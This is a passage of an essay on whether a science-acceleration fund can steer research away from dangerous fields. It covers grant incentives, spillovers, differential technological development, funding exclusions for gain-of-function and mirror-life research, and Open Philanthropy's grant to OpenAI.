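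It looks possible, then, to find some causes of scientific productivity, but researchers have only just begun. Azoulay and Fons-Rosen note that economists have done little work on what shapes the evolution of science. The *Science for Progress Initiative* at J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, still lists how best to allocate research grants as an open question.

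### Whether a lesson holds in another field

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso warn that their results may not apply to ordinary scientists, because HHMI appoints only exceptional ones. Fields also differ in what holds them back. Suppose cell biologists spend 40% of their time on grant applications, while researchers at an AI company spend 10% of theirs on similar paperwork. Halving the paperwork would give the biologists a third more time for research, but the AI researchers less than 6% more. If the AI researchers are mainly short of computing power, the extra time may not help them much.

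The US government's research grants for small firms show how much the setting matters. Several agencies give these grants under the same law, and Cohen (2026) compares how they use them. Firms funded by the Department of Energy face long development times and great technical uncertainty, and often struggle to find private investors afterwards. The Department of Defense has a different mission and uses the grants as a gateway for small firms. A rule that works well in one agency could easily fail in the other, and the failure may be hard to notice. In 2020 the National Academies found that the Department of Energy had no systematic way to track whether its grants succeeded.

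A lesson that holds in every field doesn't clearly help a funder that wants control, because it would speed up research on dangerous pathogens just as much as vaccine research. The funder could steer only if it could decide who used the lesson. A lesson that worked only in vaccine research would be more useful for steering, but the funder would probably have to run its trials in vaccine research to find it, which it could do without speeding up anything else.

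### Paying scientists to change topic

The most direct way to change what scientists study is to offer money for particular topics. Policymakers can't usually assign academic scientists to a subject, so they change the rewards and hope that scientists respond (Myers 2016). *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) measures that response at the NIH, which sometimes sets aside money for a narrow subject such as treatments for opioid abuse.

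Each of these competitions offered roughly $2–3 million. Myers measured how closely each one matched a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied. Scientists mostly applied when the topic was already close to their own, and money mattered much less. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity affected the decision about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

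From these choices, Myers worked out how much money a scientist would need to expect in return for a given change of direction. His summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), puts the figure at about $4 million for a 30% change, more than any common NIH grant provides. His 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), similarly reports that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he calls a small difference, takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

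At $4 million each, the whole $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund could shift the research direction of about thirty scientists by 30%, and the shift might not last. Myers also used the luck in NIH funding to compare winners and losers with equally good proposals. The winners published more, and their work was closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four or five years.

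The scientist spends the $4 million on research, so it isn't simply a fee for switching. Myers finds that targeted grants may even be good value overall, because the scientists who apply for them are more productive. Steering therefore doesn't have to be wasteful, but a funder has to pay a lot for a modest change of direction and keep paying to maintain it.

Scientists who do move further may do worse work. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of papers and patents, and found that the impact of new research falls steeply the further researchers move from their previous work. A fund that wanted more vaccine researchers might do better to recruit people who haven't specialised yet, though they would take years to train.

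Researchers' reluctance to switch subjects also makes it harder to hold a field back. A virologist who loses a grant will probably look for another funder before changing subjects. If she finds one, the loss of the grant will not have stopped the work.

### Where the results end up

Even when a funder gets the research it wants, it can't control what others do with the results. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied the Department of Energy's grants to small firms. Some states add their own money whenever a local firm wins a federal grant, so two similar firms can receive different amounts because they are in different states. Myers and Lanahan used these differences to estimate how many patents the extra money caused.

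For every patent the recipients produced, other inventors who benefited from the work produced three more. Many of these additional patents were in technologies substantially different from those the department had targeted, and about 40% of the spillovers occurred outside the United States. The study identified which patents were close to the target by matching the wording of the department's grant announcements to patent categories, a method the National Academies describe for an earlier version of the study.

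This is excellent for a funder that wants more invention of any kind, but less helpful for one that wants a particular invention. If, for example, half of the three extra patents fall outside the target, only 2.5 of every four patents are the kind the funder wanted, and each of those costs 1.6 times as much as the average patent. Lanahan and Myers likewise report in an early abstract that patents in a specific technology cost much more to produce than patents of any kind.

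Similarly, half of the patents that resulted from the NIH windfalls were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address. Most of these unplanned results are presumably harmless. For example, a grant for better batteries is unlikely to help anyone make a virus. But a new method for delivering genes into cells could be dual-use, and the funder might not find out until later.

### How clean energy changed direction

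Clean energy is the most encouraging case for anyone who hopes to steer technology. In 2012 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues published a model in which scientists choose between improving clean technology and improving dirty technology. When customers can easily swap one for the other, they prefer the better technology, so research goes to whichever is already ahead. Leaving out a small term, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is

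(1 + s) × (A_c/A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)).

Here A_c and A_d are the productivity of the two technologies, s is a subsidy for clean research, α is the share of machines in production, and ε measures how easily customers can swap one technology for the other. If α is one third and ε is 3, the exponent is 4/3, so when clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research pays only about 40% as much. A government then needs a subsidy of about 150% to make scientists switch. Once clean technology has overtaken dirty technology, scientists keep working on it without the subsidy, so a temporary subsidy can permanently change the direction of research.

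Inventors do respond in roughly this way. Aghion and another group of economists studied patents for car technology across 80 countries. When fuel prices were 10% higher, companies filed about 10% more patents for clean technologies such as electric motors, and fewer for combustion engines. Companies with a history of combustion-engine patents tended to keep filing them. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found that the European Union's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among the companies it regulated, without reducing their other patents.

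These results show that policy can shift a whole field, and by more than Myers's figures for individual scientists might suggest. But the shift came from the price of fuel and carbon, which governments could set without knowing much about how to organise a laboratory.

Dangerous biology also lacks several conditions that made the shift possible. Governments can measure and tax carbon, but they have no way to tax an insight that makes a pathogen easier to build. A driver who buys an electric car stops buying petrol, and so takes money away from the dirty technology. A better vaccine doesn't draw customers away from bioweapons, though it may discourage some attackers by making an attack less likely to succeed. Partial success also helps less. Halving the number of coal plants roughly halves their emissions, whereas a single laboratory could still release a deadly virus after half the others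 had closed.

### Who uses the knowledge first

Metascience is unusually open. The Institute for Progress recorded *Metascience 101* as an introduction for beginners, and said it wanted everyone to catch up with the frontier of the field. That openness makes sense if the aim is to improve science everywhere. It is a drawback for someone who wants protective research to advance faster than dangerous research, because people working on either can read the same findings.

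Suppose a danger is 11 years away and protection against it is 12 years away. A fund discovers a way to make research 10% faster. If only the protective researchers use it, they finish in 10.9 years, just before the danger arrives. If everyone uses it, the danger arrives in 10 years and the protection in 10.9, so people are still exposed for about 0.9 years, compared with one year without the speedup.

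A head start helps, but it has to be long. If people in the dangerous field start using the method after two years, the danger arrives in about 10.2 years, well before the protection. They would have to wait ten years for both to arrive at the same time, because a 10% advantage takes that long to close a one-year gap.

The dangerous field seems more likely to adopt some improvements first. A company in a race can change how its researchers work as soon as it expects to benefit. A public agency has to persuade reviewers, officials and sometimes legislators, and some of them have been hostile to metascience.

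Much of what metascience has studied so far is of little use to companies, though. For example, better peer review of grant applications doesn't help a business that doesn't award grants that way. This makes the problem smaller for frontier AI than for academic biology, but it also means the same findings won't do much for safety researchers inside AI companies.

A fund could try to keep its findings secret, but it would lose most of its influence. It can't persuade a public agency to change its rules without telling the agency why, and other agencies would soon hear about the findings.

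### Knowing how, knowing what, and being allowed to

Someone could know how to speed up research without knowing which research is dangerous. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that adding one gene to mousepox had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. They had been trying to make mice infertile to control pests. A better grant system would have helped them reach this result sooner, but wouldn't have warned anyone about it. Most evaluations of funding also don't look for such effects. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, urge evaluators of grants to small firms to ask what gets invented as well as who invents it.

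A funder that can tell which research is dangerous also needs the authority to redirect it. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. It could do this without a theory of scientific productivity because it controlled the money and had a view about which experiments were risky. But the pause covered only federally funded research.

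A progress fund has far less authority than a government. It can choose its own grants and advise public agencies on theirs. Agencies may welcome advice on how to review applications, as in the NSF's partnership with the Institute for Progress, but they might be much less willing to let a private foundation decide which subjects to slow down.

General metascience mostly produces knowledge about how to make research faster. People who study biosecurity are more likely to know which experiments are dangerous, and legislators and large funders have most of the authority over research. A progress fund might help these people work together, but speeding up science as a whole doesn't help them do so.

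### Whether cleverer people would steer better

A broader version of the argument is that people who could reason better might foresee dangers that we miss and find better ways to deal with them. Bostrom makes this case in *Superintelligence*, where he expects that more intelligent people would build superintelligent machines sooner but would also be better prepared for them. Engineers can improve most technologies by trial and error, whereas the first superintelligence may have to be safe from the start. Making it safe would then depend more on foresight, and greater intelligence might help with that more than with ordinary engineering.

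In the example with the danger 11 years away and the protection 12, suppose that better thinking speeds up the dangerous work by 10% and the protective work by 20%. The danger and the protection then both arrive in ten years, whereas a general speed-up would leave some gap between them. This result depends on the difference between the 10% and the 20%, and there is no direct evidence for a difference of that size. Protective work also may not always need more foresight than dangerous work. Designing a new pathogen may take a lot of careful reasoning, while much of biosafety consists of routine precautions that people have to follow reliably.

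Some funders have begun to support this idea directly. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, opened a grant round of about $2–4 million called Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment. Proposals in this area range from devices that connect brains to computers to methods that let parents select genes for their future children. A round like this differs from general acceleration because it funds one group of technologies in the hope that their users will also be wiser.

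Genetic methods would also take a long time to affect research. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about 11 points, once scientists understood the genetics well enough. But a child born in 2030 would not turn 25 until 2055, and Clancy's forecasters expected the danger from engineered pandemics to rise in the late 2030s. If the most serious dangers come that soon, only methods that work on adults could help in time, and nobody has yet shown that such a method can make people much more intelligent.

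Foresight doesn't bring control by itself. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and realised, years before almost anyone else, that it could lead to a bomb. In early 1939, when experiments had begun to suggest that he was right, he asked other physicists to keep their results secret, but a group in Paris published its measurements anyway. Szilard then helped persuade the US government to start its own atomic research, because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

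### How much control a fund can count on

A fund doesn't need complete control for the argument to work. It only needs enough to make up for the danger that it adds while it is learning. Let a be the amount of time by which general acceleration brings a danger forward, and b the amount by which it brings the protection forward. Let p be the chance that the fund learns something useful about steering, and c the extra time by which it can then advance the protection. On average, the fund shortens people's exposure to the danger if

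p × c > a − b.

In the earlier biology example, a 1% improvement in academic research brought a danger forward by 29 days. Protection that depends partly on politics might move forward by only 15 days, leaving 14 days of extra exposure. If the fund has a 10% chance of learning to steer research, success would have to bring the protection forward by at least another 140 days to offset that exposure on average. Researchers would have to work about 4% faster to achieve this if the protection was ten years away when steering began.

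That may be possible in a small field. Myers's results suggest that money can draw extra research towards a chosen topic for a few years, and clean energy's history suggests that prices and subsidies can do more. But neither method requires a funder to speed up all of science first. A donor who wants protection to arrive 140 days sooner can start paying for it now, rather than speed up science and accept a 90% chance of never learning how to direct its progress.

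The fund could also run its experiments in a safer field. If it wants to know whether seven-year grants produce more breakthroughs, it could run the trial among vaccine researchers, so that any speed-up during the trial would go mostly to protective work. It would need enough researchers to get a clear answer, and the result might not hold for other kinds of science.

The evidence therefore supports a limited kind of control. A funder that wants to advance a particular field can get more research there with enough sustained funding, although many of the resulting inventions will be in other fields. There is much less reason to think that a general progress fund would learn how to hold back dangerous research, or be allowed to. The possible benefit of steering research later should count for little when a fund decides how much extra danger to accept today.

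## Choosing what to fund when some fields are dangerous

A funder can influence which research happens first by paying for protective work or refusing to pay for work that looks dangerous. Funding protective work can help even if no other funder joins in, but a refusal helps only if nobody else pays for the work.

### Differential development

Differential development means advancing research that reduces risk relative to research that increases it, whatever happens to the overall pace. Bostrom (2002) introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* as "differential technological development". He doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, because there were so many independent countries and so little surveillance. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere,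 because a single breach could be fatal. He thought people could still affect how fast each technology arrived, and perhaps in what order.

In biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible. He called research "neutral" for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country does it and gains a lead over its enemies. According to EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered this as an alternative to the view that technology as a whole should slow down.

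Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, widened the idea to "differential intellectual progress". They thought a good outcome from advanced AI would depend on philosophy as well as technology, including unsolved problems about decisions and values. According to Alignment Forum's *differential intellectual progress*, building a friendly AI requires both powerful AI and a theory of how to make it friendly, while building an unfriendly one requires only powerful AI. Progress on capability alone therefore makes an unfriendly AI more likely to come first.

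In a 2020 history of these terms, Convergence Analysis proposed a still broader category, differential progress, which includes political change, such as a country adopting democracy when its people already know about it. It also noted that differential progress isn't always good overall, since it includes delaying very useful technologies that are only very slightly risky.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea to people who make research policy. They distinguish three classes of protective technology. One of them, the philosopher Anders Sandberg, gives examples of each in a later chapter (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*):

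- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. Since the 1960s, electronic locks on American nuclear weapons have made unauthorised use harder.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm and leave the dangerous technology as it is. Seat belts and airbags protect people in a crash without changing how a car drives.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals did.

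The nuclear locks also show that inventing a safeguard doesn't guarantee that people will use it. The armed forces resented the locks and took years to install them properly, and Sandberg notes that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a new name and a political slant in his essay *My techno-optimism*. He proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in response to people who want to accelerate every kind of technology. *Beyond Defensive Technology* lists both d/acc and Bostrom's proposal among the main theories of defensive technology. Buterin wanted better defences against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation, and he preferred ones that don't give a central authority more power. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth pursuing vigorously includes surveillance,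 so a funder who followed Bostrom might support a project that Buterin would regard as a threat.

Several recent programmes pay for protective uses of AI. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest in which AI systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The Future of Life Foundation paid fellows in 2025 to build AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. Forethought, a research organisation, published a case for such tools in March 2025, and in February 2026 it urged designers of international AI projects to consider differential development from the start.

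AI tools built for protection can also be used to cause harm. DARPA's contestants released their systems to the public, so attackers can use them to search for software flaws. Defenders gain more than attackers only if they patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

### Months of danger and months of protection

A simple rule helps to compare grants when research both starts and ends a time of perils. Suppose the perils would last L months without a grant. If the grant brings the danger forward by a months and the protection by b months, the perils last

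L + a − b.

Exposure therefore falls only if b is greater than a. Knowing that a grant brings a danger closer, or that it produces valuable protection, is not enough to tell whether it makes people safer overall. The figures below are invented.

| Grant | Danger comes sooner by (a) | Protection comes sooner by (b) | Change in exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General science, if protection depends only on research | 1 month | 1 month | none |
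| General science, if half the work on protection is political | 1 month | 0.5 months | +0.5 months |
| Disease surveillance | 0.1 months | 2 months | −1.9 months |
| Dual-use virology | 3 months | 2 months | +1 month |

The first general grant is neutral in Bostrom's sense because it brings the danger and the protection forward equally. The second increases exposure because the political half of the work doesn't speed up. A lasting 10% speed-up does much better. In the earlier example of perils from 2038 to 2068, it brought the danger forward by about 13 months and the protection by about 46 months.

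The surveillance grant might pay laboratories to look for new pathogens in wastewater. It looks excellent in the table, but the two-month figure is right only if detection is the last part of the protection to be ready. If good enough vaccines will take another three years, finishing the detection network two months early doesn't end the perils any sooner, so b is zero.

Surveillance can still reduce the danger while the perils last. If a grant cuts the yearly danger by a fraction f, exposure falls when, approximately,

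b + f × L > a.

If the period of peril lasts 30 years, a 1% cut in the yearly danger is worth about 3.6 months. The surveillance grant then passes easily, even if b is zero. Setting b to zero in the same formula also gives Clancy's 2% threshold for a year's advance in science.

The dual-use grant might pay virologists to study how a virus passes between hosts. The work saves vaccine designers two months, but it saves somebody who wants to cause a pandemic three. If another laboratory has already published the dangerous part, the attacker's gain, *a*, drops to zero and the grant shortens the period of peril by two months. A funder could therefore be right to refuse an application one year and accept it the next. The original version of *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) likewise argues that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology.

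b should also reflect the chance that something other than research ends the perils. If research has only a 30% chance of ending them, two months of faster protection count as only 0.6 months. The rule also gives every dangerous month equal weight. If partial defences have halved the danger by the end of the perils, each extra month at the start adds as much risk as saving two months at the end removes.

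Nobody can estimate a and b to the nearest month, so the rule is most useful when they differ greatly, as they probably do for wastewater monitoring. We can't use it to decide on a general grant, where a and b are almost equal.

### Von Neumann's objection

All this assumes that funders can advance protection more than they advance the danger. Clancy quotes passages from *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), which argued that this would not work for long. Von Neumann thought the sciences were so intertwined that nobody could suppress one harmful technology without ending all technological progress. He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to "diffuse into nothing in a decade". He also thought prohibition went against the spirit of the industrial age.

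In another passage, which appears in Lawsnap's *Can We Survive Technology*, von Neumann wrote that the more useful a technique could be, the more destabilising its effects could be. He thought the danger came from technological power itself, so getting rid of one invention wouldn't remove it. His alternative, quoted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, was a long "sequence of small, correct decisions".

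Differential development can withstand much of this objection because it needs only a temporary lead. If protective researchers work 20% faster for ten years while everyone else keeps to the usual pace, they end up two years ahead. A separation that breaks down after a decade can still provide two years of protection. *Differential technological development* quotes a related point Bostrom made in 2014, that funders can affect when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, even if every technology arrives eventually.

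Protective work is also easier to separate from dangerous work in some cases than in others. Cryptographers are already designing encryption that quantum computers shouldn't be able to break, and their designs don't help anyone build a quantum computer. A more comfortable face mask doesn't help anyone make a virus. But an explanation of how viruses escape the immune system could help both people defending against viruses and people trying to make them. Von Neumann's claim looks strongest for basic science, and a progress fund that reforms academic research will mostly speed up basic science.

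Past bans have had mixed results. Von Neumann worried about weather control. A treaty against using it as a weapon opened for signature in 1977, and Sandberg notes that militarily useful weather control still doesn't exist. The treaty may have had little to do with this, because the methods armies had tried were unreliable. A ban on lasers designed to blind people came into force in 1998, before any army had used them in battle. The US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because anyone could copy the code.

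Sandberg concludes that bans on a technology tend to work when it needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. They tend to fail when people have strong reasons to develop it and can do so cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. None of the bans he examined worked perfectly. Dangerous biology seems to be getting harder to ban effectively as equipment gets cheaper.

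### When delay holds back protection too

Some protective research can't get far until the dangerous technology exists in some form, as Amodei argues about AI safety. If so, delaying the technology by a year also delays the protection by a year, and the period of danger lasts as long as before.

Slowing down can even raise the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models several rules for pacing AI, including a ceiling on the hazard rate. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as the main estimate assumes, the ceiling raises the risk of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. Developers then have to slow down so much to stay under the ceiling that the smaller danger adds up over many more months. The result depends on how the model defines the hazard, but it suggests that a funder who wants to slow a field down needs some reason to believe that people will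 use the extra time well.

Expanding the use of a technology slowly can help in a different way from slowing research. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn about a technology by using it and may find ways to make it safe as they go. If harm is harder to prevent once the technology is in use everywhere, people have reason to expand its use slowly, both to find out whether it is dangerous and to develop vaccines, rules or other protection while the problem is still small. A research funder has limited power over this because companies and governments usually decide how widely to use a technology.

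Delaying a single field can also change which danger comes first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers slowing AI, synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology together, so that delaying one doesn't leave people exposed to another, though the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve. If AI is the most dangerous of the three, delaying it alone by another year might still reduce total risk. But a delay of centuries probably wouldn't, because people would face the other new technologies without help from advanced AI.

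### Sorting fields wrongly

Sandbrink and colleagues say their approach requires being able to predict what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible. But predictions have often been badly wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth bombers.

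The Soviet censors were professionals looking for this kind of danger, so a peer-review panel that spends ten minutes on a grant's security implications is unlikely to do better. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, for example, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to judge because people find so many uses for them.

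Experts can also disagree after careful thought. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting. He accepted that it was dangerous, but he expected people to face that danger sooner or later and thought superintelligence could help with all the other dangers. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted work on AI safety to outpace work on AI capability. A donor following Bostrom's list could have funded AI capability, while one following their advice funded safety.

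A few serious mistakes can outweigh many good decisions. Suppose a correctly chosen grant brings protection forward by one month, and a wrongly chosen one brings a danger forward by a year. The programme then reduces exposure on average only if fewer than one grant in 13 is a mistake. If a mistake brings a danger forward by only one month, the programme reduces exposure as long as more than half the grants are chosen correctly. A funder should therefore worry most about work that could bring a danger forward by a long time, even if it seems likely to be protective.

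### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy tried to influence a dangerous field from inside by recommending a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the agreement. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research the money would pay for. It hoped to improve OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and that the two men shared a house.

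The case for the grant was that OpenAI would go ahead anyway, so the funder could gain a say in how it was run without adding much to its budget. The $30 million came to almost a quarter of the donations OpenAI received as a nonprofit, which it later put at about $130 million. The grant had looked smaller because OpenAI's founders and other backers had announced pledges of $1 billion. Without the grant, though, a richer donor might have filled the gap.

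Critics argue that the $30 million grant to OpenAI gave money and respectability to a laboratory that went on to start a commercial race. Microsoft invested $1 billion two years after the grant, so the $30 million probably didn't have a large lasting effect on OpenAI's pace. The respectability may have mattered more, since it could have made some researchers who cared about safety more willing to work there.

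The influence was real but didn't last. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The board had the formal power to remove Altman, but it couldn't keep him out when employees and investors opposed the decision.

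We can't observe what OpenAI would have done without the grant. Karnofsky may have improved decisions that outsiders never heard about, and neither a nor b in the rule is known. The case is still a reason for caution, because a funder that pays for influence can't take back its money or endorsement, but can lose the influence as soon as the organisation finds larger backers.

### Separate instruments for speed and safety

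Clancy recommends treating speed and safety as separate objectives and pursuing both, with somewhat more weight on speed. He prefers this to weighing one against the other in each grant. When judging a reform that would accelerate science, a funder could then usually set aside its effect on catastrophic biological risk and support other projects that reduce that risk directly.

Clancy wants science policy to follow a general principle in economics, which is to use a separate policy for each market failure. He compares this to climate policy, where a government can cut taxes to help the economy grow and subsidise renewable energy to reduce emissions. Supporters of degrowth think the two goals can't be separated in this way, and want the economy itself to slow down.

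This has a large practical advantage, because a programme officer improving peer review doesn't have to estimate a and b for thousands of future projects. In the table, a general grant that adds half a month of exposure and a surveillance grant that removes 1.9 months together reduce exposure by 1.4 months. A donor who cares only about catastrophe would do better to spend everything on surveillance if a second surveillance grant worked nearly as well as the first. Clancy's approach suits a donor who also wants the gains in health and income.

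The approach can fail if there is no good instrument for improving safety. For example, the missing protection against a pandemic might be a treaty, which no grant can buy. Clancy says his recommendation depends on good safety instruments existing. He believes there are various options, but did not study them in his report. Protective research may also grow slowly even with plenty of money, because persuading established scientists to change direction is so expensive.

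Separate budgets also make it easy to credit a safety grant with protection that would have happened anyway. If a health ministry was about to pay for the surveillance network, a donor who pays first removes very little exposure, while the general grant still adds its half month. The two grants balance only if enough of the safety work would not have happened without the donor, or if the donor finds another safety project that nobody else would have funded.

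Clancy's recommendation also requires someone to fund safety work. Open Philanthropy came fairly close to following it, because it had a biosecurity programme alongside its innovation work. A government that doubled its science budget but left biosecurity funding unchanged would be following only half of his advice.

Finally, some projects are too dangerous to offset with a grant elsewhere. If one experiment could bring a danger forward by five years, the table's surveillance grant would have to succeed about 32 times over to make up for it. In a footnote, Clancy makes an exception for areas of unusually clear risk, such as gain-of-function research. This research changes an organism so that it can do something new, and the dangerous kind makes a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading.

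### Refusing to fund dangerous research

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on research that could make infectious agents and toxins more harmful or more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be serious. The order ended federal funding for such research in "countries of concern", such as China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also paused funding for it in the United States until the White House had written a new policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal money for life-science research for up to five years.

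The White House was supposed to finish the policy within 120 days, but it missed the deadline in early September 2025, so the pause continued without the permanent rules meant to replace it. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the 2014 to 2017 pause had not covered, but this request didn't stop privately funded laboratories from continuing their work.

The definition has proved hard to apply. In the summer of 2025 the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and scientists complained that it was stopping ordinary work on treatments. Researchers often make bacteria resistant to a drug to learn how resistance arises. If a broad exclusion stops ten protective studies for each dangerous one, it can lengthen the dangerous period by delaying protection more than it delays the threat.

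Refusing to fund research also achieves little if another funder steps in. Since 1996, US law has banned federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private donors kept funding work on embryonic stem cells, and Sandberg notes that some states added money to stop the research from moving overseas. The ban reduced the federal government's role, but research continued in the United States and elsewhere.

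Refusing a dangerous grant achieves less when many other funders might accept it. Suppose that one funder turns down the virology grant in the table, and that ten others each have a 20% chance of accepting it. The chance that at least one accepts is about 89%, so the refusal prevents about a tenth of a month of exposure on average, instead of a whole month. Having many funders also helps protective work, because a good vaccine project that nine funders reject can still go ahead if the tenth accepts it. This is a strong reason for a small fund to concentrate on protective grants. Refusal has more effect when it comes from a government that pays for most of a field, and dangerous virology probably has fewer private backers than stem cells did.

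Mirror life is a more promising case for exclusion. Its organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread widely. They thought nobody was likely to create one for at least a decade. They said that unless strong evidence emerged that mirror organisms would be safe, nobody should make them and funders should announce that they won't support attempts.

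The proposed exclusion covers only the creation of mirror organisms, not research on individual mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs. The proposal is not legally binding, and neither is the precautionary global moratorium that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended in 2025.

Mirror organisms meet several of Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban. Few groups could make one, the work would take them years, and some of the scientists who once hoped to do it signed the warning. Most of the practical benefits seem to be available from mirror molecules alone, so little would be lost by not making the organisms. By contrast, laboratories and careers already depend on gain-of-function research, and virologists disagree about how much it helps to prevent pandemics.

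A progress fund could adopt both exclusions without giving up much of its mission. It could write them into its agreements with new research institutes and encourage the public agencies it advises to do the same. But it would still speed up any research that nobody had thought to exclude. A list of forbidden experiments might well have missed the Australian mousepox experiment, for example, because it began as pest control research. A funder can partly address this problem by requiring grantees who find an unexpected danger to pause and report it before they continue or publish. This requirement doesn't depend on anyone predicting the result.
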